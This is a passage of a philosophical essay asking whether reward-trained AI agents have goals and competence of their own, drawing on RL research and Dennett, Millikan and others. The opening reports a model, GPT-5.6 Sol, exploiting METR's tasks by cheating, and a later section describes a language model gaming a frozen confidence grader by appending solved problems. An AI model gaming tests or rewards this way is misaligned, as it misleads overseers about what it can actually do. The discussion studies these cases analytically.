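METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tests can measure reliably. Judging by other benchmarks and the general trend, METR believes that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says that the review did not alter its conclusions.)

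The model did the same things under all three rules, so the change in standard alone raised the estimate by a factor of more than 20. A pupil who photographs the answer sheet in a locked office has not shown any knowledge of chemistry, even if getting into the office took skill. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's successful exploits were achievements of some kind, but not the kind METR wanted to measure. Its cheating also does not show that it wanted reward for its own sake. It may have wanted a passing result, or it may simply have learned habits that had worked before.

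This is a problem for the second premise, because METR's rules, not the reward function, determined whether a run showed competence at the task. The critic can reply that METR is also outside the agent, so the standard still belongs to other people. But the critic then concedes that the reward function is not what makes the standard theirs. A chess program that chose its moves entirely by hand-written rules and had never received a reward would also be judged by other people's standard when somebody tested it.

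### Reward as evidence

An agent might also learn from reward without treating it as the thing to maximise. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that humans work this way. He starts from the puzzle that reward has to be simple enough for the brain to produce from birth, so that it can drive learning, but is also supposed to be what people ultimately try to achieve. If reward comes from things like sugar and sex, it can drive learning from birth, but science and love then look like mere means to pleasant signals. Proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish is a more plausible ultimate goal, but people have to learn to want such things, and that learning would already have needed something to aim at.

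His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls *basic value* and which the mind tries to maximise. He compares them with signals from the retina, which help people judge how far away an object is. The judgement is about the object, even though the signal updates it. On this view, someone who stimulated their own reward system would be producing misleading evidence, much like an optical illusion. Other information can also change the estimate of basic value. A person who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less without tasting anything new.

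The ordinary temporal-difference rule can still learn basic value from such signals if they are right on average. If an apple is worth 0.6, signals of 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 average to the correct value. But if basic value is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the signal from every doughnut is too high, and eating more doughnuts will not correct the error. De Font-Reaulx gives this as a case where learning fails to converge on the true values.

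If this is right, someone else could control all of an agent's rewards without setting its standard, just as a stage magician can control what people see without deciding what is there. That would be a strong reply to the second premise, but it is hard to say what makes healthy eating, rather than sugar, the thing the signal is evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and allows that nothing in the world may correspond to it. He imagines Kurt, who devotes his life to holiness although there may be no such property. But a person can be misled about value only if something determines the right answer.

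DQN does not seem to have a hidden target that its reward indicates. Its learning rule uses each reward directly, without estimating what the reward is evidence of. Engineers could build a machine that treats reward as evidence of what its designers want. Such a machine might well refuse to press its own reward button, but the standard it was trying to meet would even more clearly be other people's.

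### What remains of the second premise

The reward function does set a standard for training. It determines what the learning procedure strengthens in the situations that come up, and anyone can use it to score the result. The second premise is still nearly true of AlphaZero, which is rewarded for winning, and CoinRun does little to weaken a critic's claim that AlphaZero's competence is derivative on the standard reading.

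However, the premise is false as a general claim about trained agents. The CoinRun agent reliably reached the right-hand end of levels it had never seen, although its reward function did not specify reaching that end as a goal. The critic can point out that people designed the levels and put the coins there. That explains how the agent came to move right, but causing a result is different from specifying it as the standard of success. Similarly, parents who always take the same route to the playground may teach a child to turn left at the church without ever deciding that turning left is the goal.

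The experiments show that we can predict what the agent will do, even when obstacles are in the way, by assuming that it is heading for the right-hand end. This does not establish that moving right is the agent's *own* standard, since we can also predict a river's course around obstacles by assuming that it is heading for the sea. For moving right to be the agent's own standard, stopping halfway would have to be a failure for the agent and not merely a different movement.

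## Rewards the agent generates or learns for itself

The main argument singles out machines only if its third premise is that other people specify the agent's reward function. The CoinRun agent fits this premise because Langosco and colleagues decided that only the coin would earn reward. But some agents learn without a task score and compute their reward from their own internal variables.

The idea that an agent can generate its own rewards comes from psychology. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues trace the term "intrinsically motivated" to a 1950 paper about rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. In other experiments, hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating. The appeal of exploring persists even when no food follows, so a learned association with food does not explain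 it, because that association would fade.

*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) describes intrinsic reward functions as those that combine or compare variables inside the agent, regardless of what the variables represent or what the task is. The gap between what an agent predicted and what it observed is such a variable, unlike a game score.

### Curiosity

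An agent can learn a model that predicts what it will observe after each action, and receive reward when the prediction is wrong. Researchers call this *curiosity*. The reward is

$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ turns a screen image into a shorter list of features. The less probable the next observation was according to the model, the larger the reward. With logarithms to base 2, an event with probability 1/2 earns 1, an event with probability 1/8 earns 3, and a certain event earns nothing. As the model improves, familiar events earn less and less, so the agent has to find something new.

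In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this kind of reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. In practice, the reward was the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

They also removed the signal that tells an agent when an episode has ended, because it reveals information about success. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. An agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will learn to score well, although its reward doesn't depend directly on bricks or points. Without the signal, losing the last life only returns the agent to the start of the game. The agents still mostly avoided this, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

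In most of the games, the curious agents learned to score points. One version did better than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the ball hits more of them, so an agent that seeks surprises collects points as a by-product. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant with eight joints began to walk. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually got so long that they broke the emulator. But in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, exploring had little to do with scoring, and a curious agent could do worse than random play.

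Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. That would support the view that the agent's competence still depends on people, who built a world in which looking for novelty tends to raise the score, even if they didn't write the score into the agent's reward.

Curiosity rewards also have a well-known weakness, which is that an agent can keep earning them from random events, however often it has seen them. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze with nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while one that also got curiosity rewards usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels. Even a perfect model can give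 each channel only a probability of 1/8, so every change of channel earns a reward of 3, while a corridor the agent knows well earns 0. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably.

An agent that changes channels all day earns a high curiosity reward but does badly by our standard. Even when a curious agent plays Breakout well, people call it good because it scores points, which its reward doesn't measure. So curious agents are a problem for the second premise as well as the third, since their reward function doesn't determine the standard by which people judge their competence.

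Similar rewards may help to explain animal behaviour. Keller, Kirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, simulated zebrafish that learn a model of their surroundings and use it only to generate reward, not to plan. They compared these agents with real fish and report that this kind of exploration predicts the fish's behaviour and whole-brain activity. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a sequel, studies fruit flies. People chose the reward for the simulated fish, even if real fish have a similar one that no person chose.

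### Searching for a reward

Singh and colleagues separate two things that designers usually treat as one: the reward an agent learns from, and the measure by which somebody judges its life as a whole. They call this measure *fitness*, after the reproductive success of animals. The best reward function is then the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness on average:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

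Here *h* is the whole history of an agent that learns from the reward function *r* in a randomly chosen environment, and *F(h)* is the fitness of that history. Two experiments showed that other rewards can lead to higher fitness than the obvious choice for *r*, which is to reward whatever counts towards fitness.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box could contain food, which escaped unless the agent ate it at the step right after opening the box. The agent's fitness was the number of times it ate. In the harder version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. A computer tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

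The best reward function that depended only on hunger gave 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 at every other step. The best one overall gave a hungry agent −0.05 at most steps, but only −0.01 when it had just opened a box. This small difference led agents to "play" with the empty boxes, so they already knew the way when food appeared. They also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, because an open box took ten steps on average to close again and the walk to the other one was usually shorter. Agents with the hunger-only reward mostly waited beside one box.

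The other experiment had a bigger effect. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and could see it only when standing on the same square. After each meal, a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The reward was a weighted sum of two terms: 1 for eating, and a novelty term

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took two steps ago scores 0.5, and one it took twenty steps ago scores 0.95.

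| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Birds rewarded only for eating usually got stuck after about one worm. Their learned model predicted food where they had already found some, so they kept returning there. Random movement worked much better, and a reward mostly for novelty worked better still. That reward needed a small weight on eating, because without it the birds would rarely have eaten a worm even when standing on one.

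Potential-based shaping could not have produced this result, because it never changes which policy is best, and these birds needed a different policy. Singh and colleagues explain that the extra rewards make up for the agent's limitations. The agents with boxes had short lives, and the birds couldn't see the worm. An agent with unlimited time and a full view of an unchanging environment would need only a reward for eating.

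These experiments show that even an ideal designer might give an agent a reward that differs from what the designer wants. They count less against the third premise, because although a computer picked the winning reward function, Singh and colleagues had written the fitness measure, chosen the features that rewards could depend on and narrowed down the candidate values by trying some out. The agents had no part in the search and learned from whatever reward function they were given. The designers still set the standard, but they applied it in the test that selected the reward function rather than in the reward itself.

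### Rewards from bodily needs

Animals find water rewarding when they are thirsty and not when they have just drunk a lot. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a formula. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal value called its set point. The animal's *drive* is the distance of its current state *H* from these set points:

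$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

where $h_i$ is the current value of a variable, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and *m* and *n* control how fast the drive grows. The reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

When body temperature is the only variable, with a set point of 37 °C and *m* = *n* = 1, the drive is the distance from the set point. If an animal at 35 °C moves under a lamp and warms by 1.5 degrees, its drive falls from 2 to 0.5, so the reward is 1.5. If it had started at 37 °C, the same warming would have raised its drive from 0 to 1.5, for a reward of −1.5. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. Warming from 35 to 36 °C then gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, and warming from 36 to 37 °C gives only 1 − 0 = 1, so the same amount of warming is worth more to a colder animal.

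Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises its discounted deviation from the set points. The shaping result from the previous section gives a quick way to see why. One can split the reward into two parts:

$$r_t = -(1-\gamma)\,D(H_{t+1}) + [\,D(H_t) - \gamma D(H_{t+1})\,]$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, with −*D* as the potential, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The remaining term is a penalty for being away from the set points. Without discounting (γ = 1), this penalty vanishes, and the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whether or not the animal nearly freezes in between.

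Keramati and Gutkin tested their theory on an experiment with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Every day, animals received a cue and then an injection of alcohol. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, they got the cue without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agents could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing. They learned to warm up because doing nothing let their temperature move further from normal, which led to more punishment. Like the animals, they became too warm when the alcohol didn't come. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends this approach to eating habits over longer periods.

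No list of good and bad events could replace this reward, because the same lamp can be good or bad. Someone still has to choose the variables and the set points. In a simulation, a programmer enters the 37. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that homeostatic theories leave the origin of animals' set points to be explained by evolution.

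### Language models that grade themselves or set their own tasks

The language models described earlier earned reward when a program found their final answer correct. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the correct answers with the model's own confidence. At each point in an answer, a model gives every word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Their method, Intuitor, measures how far these probabilities are from being all equal:

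$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_{ij}\big)$$

where $|o|$ is the length of the answer, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of fragment *j* at position *i*. With a vocabulary of only two words, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes the more confident ones more likely.

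Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards and then tested it on mathematics and programming:

| What earned reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Agreeing with the model's most common answer | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| The model's own confidence | 61.2% | 15.3% |

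Rewarding the model's confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which was not part of the training. This can only work if the model is more confident when it is right, a tendency it got from its original training on text. A model that was confidently wrong would learn to make its mistakes more often. Zhao, Kang and colleagues leave open whether their method teaches new abilities or only sharpens existing ones, a question Yue and colleagues raised about rewarding correct answers.

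In another test, a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model in training measured its own confidence. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding average confidence leads to lasting improvement, and proposes a more selective reward based on comparisons between several answers.

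Intuitor still needs people to supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both invent and solve the problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer runs the programs to check the answers. Apart from the model itself, the process started from one example, a program that returns its input.

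The model earns 1 for a correct solution. For inventing a problem, it earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar r$ is the share of its own attempts that succeed. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each problem. A problem it solves once earns 0.875, one it solves seven times earns 0.125, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. Very hard problems are therefore a gamble, because all eight attempts may fail. On average, the model does best with problems that it solves about a quarter of the time, and as it improves, it has to invent harder ones.

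Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6. The first model's mathematics score improved most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on programs.

"Zero" means that people supplied no problems for this training, though they did supply other things. Zhao, Wu and colleagues chose the three kinds of task and wrote the instructions for inventing new tasks. They also wrote filters that rejected programs if they used certain software packages or gave different outputs when run twice. Like the earlier language models, this one had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

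### The objection that people design these rewards too

The critic can reply that people wrote every formula in this section. Burda and colleagues decided that surprise would earn reward, just as AlphaZero's designers decided that winning would. Burda and colleagues also say their wider aim is to improve performance on tasks that people care about. The critic could conclude that intrinsic rewards replace one human objective with another and give the agent no more control over its objective than before.

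People did write the formulas, as the objection says, but a general rule for forming goals specifies far less about what the agent will pursue than a task score does. Mnih and colleagues also used one rule for all their Atari games, the clipped change in the score, but somebody had already decided what would score points in each game. The curiosity formula doesn't mention bricks, coins or enemies, and if the game changes, different events earn reward without anyone editing it. Even in the same game, two curious agents can get different rewards for the same event if only one of them has seen it before.

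Some agents choose explicit goals. Lintunen and colleagues describe one called RIG, which compresses its observations into short lists of numbers. It picks a point *g* from the space of these lists as its goal and earns

$$R = -\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

so the reward rises as its situation gets closer to the goal. Engineers decided how to measure the distance, but the goals depend on what the agent has seen. Another system, DIAYN, has numbered skills that mean nothing at first. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability with which a second network can tell from the agent's situation which skill it is using. If this probability is 0.9 the reward is −0.11, and if it is 0.1 the reward is −2.3, so the agent learns skills that are easy to tell apart. Simulated bodies trained in this way learned to run, hop and flip, although nobody had asked for any of these.

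In DIAYN, the engineers set a standard for having distinguishable skills, but not for hopping, which some agents learned to do. Their influence is like that of parents who encourage a child to follow her interests. These parents have some influence on what she becomes good at, but much less than parents who drill her for a piano exam. If she becomes an expert on beetles, her parents haven't set the standard for identifying a beetle.

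But an agent doesn't necessarily decide more when its designers decide less. If an engineer had an agent draw its goals from a lottery, the goals would be almost entirely open, but we would attribute them to chance, not to the agent. A curious agent can't conclude that changing television channels is a waste of time and stop being curious about it. A person who has watched television all day can at least regret it, even though people can't choose what interests them either. The critic objects that these agents have no way to assess their own goals, and making the rule more general doesn't give them one.

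The third premise therefore holds if it means that people wrote the rule that produces the reward, but not if it means that people decided what each agent would be rewarded for. The following table lists the methods roughly in order of how much the designers decide, starting with the most.

| Method | What people still decide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | Which events count as success | How to bring them about |
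| Reward found by search | The measure of fitness, and what a reward may depend on | Which reward the agent learns from |
| Homeostatic reward | The bodily variables and their set points | What is rewarding at a given moment |
| Confidence (Intuitor) | The problems, and confidence as the measure | Which answers earn reward |
| Self-set tasks (Absolute Zero) | The kinds of task, and how to check answers | The tasks themselves |
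| Curiosity | The formula, the features and the environment | Which events earn reward |
| Self-chosen goals (RIG) | How to compare situations | The goals |

The order of Intuitor and Absolute Zero is debatable because it depends on whether judging answers matters more than choosing questions. Intuitor lets the model do only the first, and Absolute Zero only the second. The ranking also applies only to the standard reading. On the credit reading, Absolute Zero would move close to the top because its model learned from so much human writing, and Singh's bird would move down because it had to learn its way around from nothing.

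## The comparison with evolution and living things

People don't choose what they find rewarding either. Biologists explain our liking for sugar and dislike of pain by natural selection. If competence is derivative whenever something outside the agent specifies its standard, which is the fourth premise of the main argument, then human competence seems to be derivative too. This casts doubt on the premise.

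The comparison can also help the critic, since a living thing, unlike a chess program, can die of its failures. On the content reading, the question is whether evolution gave human thoughts their meaning the way designers give meaning to a machine's states, and on the stake reading, it is whether only living things can have something to lose.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

In Dennett's example of the vending machine shipped to Panama, people's purposes alone determine which coins it is a mistake to accept. If a local soft-drink company picked the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, then accepting the first one is correct, since that is now the machine's job. If the machine got to Panama by accident, accepting the first one means nothing until somebody puts the machine to use. The inside of the machine is the same in both cases. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*,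 Dennett (1993) explains that he chose a very simple device so that nobody would argue about it, and that he wanted his opponents to show what is different about more complicated cases.

In his complicated case, someone wants to see the year 2401 and can hibernate until then in a capsule, which will need power and protection for four centuries. A fixed building could be demolished to make way for a motorway, so the sleeper puts the capsule in a giant mobile robot. Since the sleeper can't give instructions, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may have to compete for fuel with other people's robots, or form alliances with them. It will work out new goals as its situation changes, and some of these may be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

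Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say the same of this robot. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living bodies as "survival machines" for their genes, and Dennett argues that this puts us in the robot's position:

1. The robot's intentionality is derived, however sophisticated the robot is, because its owner built it to preserve the owner.
2. Natural selection built human beings to preserve their genes.
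3. If being built to preserve something else makes the robot's intentionality derived, it makes ours derived too.

Therefore, human intentionality is derived.

Dennett accepts this conclusion. He allows that our interests can diverge from those of our genes, as when people use contraception, but the robot can also end up with projects its owner would not have wanted. In *Postscript, 1994*, he wrote that he was surprised that philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical, because nobody disputes the biology behind it, only its importance.

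The argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that human thoughts have original intentionality can conclude that being built to preserve something else doesn't make intentionality derived, which removes the support for the first premise. Either way, the robot and its builder are in the same category. This is awkward for a critic who says that AlphaZero's states have only derived content because people chose its reward, but that a human player's thoughts have original content.

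### Whether natural selection has purposes to hand on

An obvious reply is that the sleeper wants to wake up in 2401, whereas genes don't want anything. The robot can get its purpose from its owner, but natural selection has no purposes to pass on to us. On this view, any intentionality we have must be original.

Dennett answers that selection can favour a feature for a reason even though nothing represents that reason. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped, since an animal whose heart pumped silently would have lived and one whose heart thumped without pumping would have died. He also thinks that natural selection differs from an engineer only in degree. Selection can only filter the variations that happen to arise, but some engineers also just adopt a good solution if it occurs to them, with no guarantee that it will.

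The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, arguing in *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (1996) that the intentionality of minds is quite different. He also claimed that only minds can select, which *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* rejects. In *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett replied that Fodor had missed the best thing about Darwin's theory, which is that it can explain how meaning develops in small steps from things that have none. *Darwin's Algorithm, Natural Selective History, and Intentionality Naturalized* traces much of their disagreement to different ideas of what the theory of natural selection includes and what a theory of intentionality has to explain.

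Dennett's reply makes it plausible that functions can arise without anyone intending them, but it also makes "derived" an odd word for them. The word "milk" on a shopping list gets its meaning from a shopper. If hearts and beliefs got their functions from a process in which nobody wanted anything, then nobody gave them those functions. Our intentionality would have a cause, as it does on almost any view.

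The critic could use this to restore the contrast, since a machine's content would come from people's purposes and ours would not. But it is hard to see why content should be less real because its maker had a purpose. For centuries shepherds have bred sheepdogs by keeping the ones that herded well, so a sheepdog's talent for tracking a sheep's movements is partly the work of people with a purpose. A wolf's similar talent isn't, yet the dog sees the sheep as much as the wolf does. So the fourth premise is false on the content reading, at least as a general claim. AlphaZero's states may still not be about anything, but if they aren't, the reason must be something other than who set the standard.

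### What selection explains

Another reply is that people know directly what they mean. In one thought experiment, someone secretly moves a man called Jones to a planet with no horses, only "schmorses", which look the same but are a different species. Jones sees one and thinks "horse". Those who believe in original intentionality hold that he either has or hasn't made a mistake, even if nobody could discover which. Dennett thinks there is no hidden fact here, just as there is none in the case of the vending machine. If he is right, Jones has no special authority about what he means, however sure he feels.

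Nanay also objects to the comparison between selection and design because philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection can explain an individual's traits at all. Elliott Sober argued that it can't, because selection only eliminates. For example, an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful trait. The other dies, and the survivor has a daughter who inherits the trait. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it, and she would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Karen Neander replied that selection can help to explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. Dennett's argument depends on something like Neander's view, which Nanay considers controversial.

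Nanay also argues that a designer's plan gives an object its function more directly than selection does. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it for that. Selection acted on the hearts of a woman's ancestors, not on her own, so it can explain her heart's function only if her heart is the same type of thing as theirs. Defining the type by function would be circular, since function is what we are trying to explain. Defining it by shape would exclude malformed hearts, which are still hearts. Defining it by common ancestry would group an eagle's wing with an ancient amphibian's foreleg, which is a different type of limb. One could count only recent ancestors, but he thinks we can't say how recent without asking what selection favoured the limb for, which makes the definition circular again.

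He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours is not, though he adds that this doesn't show computers can't think. His argument seems to fit a hand-written program better than a trained network. The designers' plan explains why AlphaZero as a whole has the purpose of winning. But nobody at DeepMind designed any part of the network to track king safety, and training runs with the same plan produced networks that preferred different defences. If content is derived only when the designers' plan is enough to explain it, much of the content AlphaZero learned may not be derived.

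In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection is essential for understanding the mind, but disagrees about how precisely it determines what a signal means. If someone tosses a lead pellet past a frog, the frog may snap at it. Whether the signal from its eye was wrong depends on whether it meant "fly" or just "small dark moving thing". Dennett thinks that when several interpretations of a signal's function are well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct. Millikan thinks that what selection favoured is usually fairly definite, and that any vagueness is limited to the particular cases where it occurs. She warns that poor evidence about the past does not show that the past itself was indeterminate.

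Millikan also argues that we can predict sensible behaviour only because something designed the creature to behave sensibly. She compares this to seeing one corner of a sheet of paper whose ink marks match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, an animal's sensible behaviour so far is a reason to expect more only if selection, or something that selection produced, shaped it to act that way. If she is right, a history of design doesn't make a creature's thoughts any less its own, because nothing could have thoughts without such a history. She mentions that learning, like natural selection, can select for effects, so trained networks might have functions too.

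### Norms that come from staying alive

Even if AlphaZero's states have content of their own, AlphaZero may have nothing to lose. On the stake reading, that would make its competence derivative. Many philosophers and biologists think that living things do have something to lose, because they are alive.

In the late 1950s, the biologist David Rogers filmed a white blood cell chasing a bacterium among red blood cells and engulfing it. A report from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) raises the question of whether this was agency, and notes that biology has no widely accepted theory of agency. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) offers one. It starts from the idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms, and derives three conditions for agency from this idea.

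*Individuality* means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing and repairing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts hold together and it does something an observer finds useful.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. It doesn't have to supply all the energy, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Statistics about what influences what are not a reliable test either, because a person diving into the sea moves much like a person who has fallen off the cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations:

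$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, which holds only during a period *T*, the agent can change some of the conditions, called *p*. The diver used her own muscles to end her contact with the cliff, although gravity controls her fall.

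*Normativity* means the system can succeed or fail by its own norm. Planets don't meet this condition because they can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an action because it isn't directed at anything.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
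|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a creature counts as an agent depends on the interaction. A kitten is an agent when it hunts, but not when its mother pulls it closer to keep it warm.

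According to Barandiaran and colleagues, living things have norms because they are precarious. A cell has to keep replacing its own parts, and if certain reactions stop, it falls apart. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, regardless of what anyone thinks. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living organisms, and they allow for social and psychological norms as well as biological ones. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces a path from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

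AlphaZero doesn't seem to meet their conditions. It doesn't produce or repair its own parts, and its stored network lasts equally well whether it wins or loses. AlphaGo Zero is a slightly less clear case, because a new network replaced the old one only if it did well enough in test matches, so winning helped a network stay in use. But DeepMind's engineers set up the matches and kept the computers running, and the network did nothing to maintain itself except play Go.

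### The regress of rewards

Hamidi and Deacon use a similar idea to explain what reinforcement learning lacks. They say that when an agent gets its reward function from an engineer, "its normativity is borrowed, not generated". They think the same is true of agents with intrinsic rewards.

Hamidi and Deacon think it is not enough to say that evolution gives animals their rewards as engineers give machines theirs. One can explain an animal's rewards by its bodily needs, such as keeping its temperature near a set point, and explain the set points by evolution. But evolution requires things that already survive and reproduce, so it can't explain where the first of those things came from. Evolution also has no goals of its own. Hamidi and Deacon therefore look to physics for the end of this chain of explanations.

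According to the second law of thermodynamics, an isolated system tends towards equilibrium, where energy has spread out and nothing more can happen. A living thing has to stay away from equilibrium, but this doesn't distinguish it from a candle flame, which also stays away from equilibrium while its wax lasts. The flame uses up the wax that keeps it going, and nothing in the flame limits the burning. Hamidi and Deacon look for a process that limits itself in a way that preserves the conditions for its own existence.

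Their model is the *autogen*, a hypothetical structure resembling a simple virus that doesn't need a host. It combines two chemical processes:

1. In the first, molecules speed up each other's production. For instance, molecule A helps to make B, and B helps to make A. Left alone, this reaction would use up its raw materials.
2. In the second, molecules of another kind join together into a container. Left alone, this would stop when those molecules ran out.
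3. The reaction that makes A and B also produces the molecules that form the container. Containers therefore tend to form where the reaction is fastest, and they enclose A and B.
4. Enclosing them holds the reaction in check before it can use up everything around it.
5. If something breaks the container, A and B can react with fresh raw materials. This makes more of both and also more container molecules, so the structure closes up again. If the pieces form more than one container, it has reproduced.

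Each process creates the conditions the other needs and keeps it from running out of control. The molecules come and go, but the pattern remains through cycles of damage and repair. Hamidi and Deacon consider this pattern a minimal self that acts on its own behalf. Its norm is to persist, which it can succeed or fail to do, and nobody gave it that norm. They add that the pattern can be inherited, and that template molecules such as DNA could later have taken over part of the work of passing it on. On their account, the system that interprets genetic information came before the molecules that carry it.

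They offer the autogen as a pattern that processes in the brain might follow, but acknowledge that they have not shown how such a process would start a Darwinian competition there. They also acknowledge that they don't explain how agency changed when organisms became multicellular or developed nervous systems. They claim that minimal agency of this kind is necessary for a satisfying theory of human agency, but not that it is sufficient.

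It is hard to get from the fact that an autogen persists to the claim that it has a norm of persisting. If an autogen breaks open where there are no raw materials, its molecules drift apart. Hamidi and Deacon call this a failure, but one could also call it simply the end of a chemical process. We can predict a river's course by assuming that it is heading for the sea. An autogen differs from a river in that it produces the structure that keeps it going, but this may not be enough to make falling apart bad *for* the autogen.

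The regress also fails to separate people from machines. People inherit their set points from evolution rather than generating them, so if inheriting a norm means borrowing it, people borrow theirs too. If a norm can pass from the first self-maintaining things through evolution to people and still be their own, Hamidi and Deacon have to explain why it can't pass one step further, from people to a machine. They can answer that people still maintain themselves and current machines do not. But then the difference lies in how the system is organised now, and the history of its rewards is irrelevant.

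### Some harder cases

A bacterium that swims towards sugar is the ideal case for the self-maintenance account. The sugar helps keep the bacterium alive, and it changes its movement when it detects some. If it swam the wrong way for long enough, it would die. This is true whether or not anyone interprets its behaviour or gives it a task.

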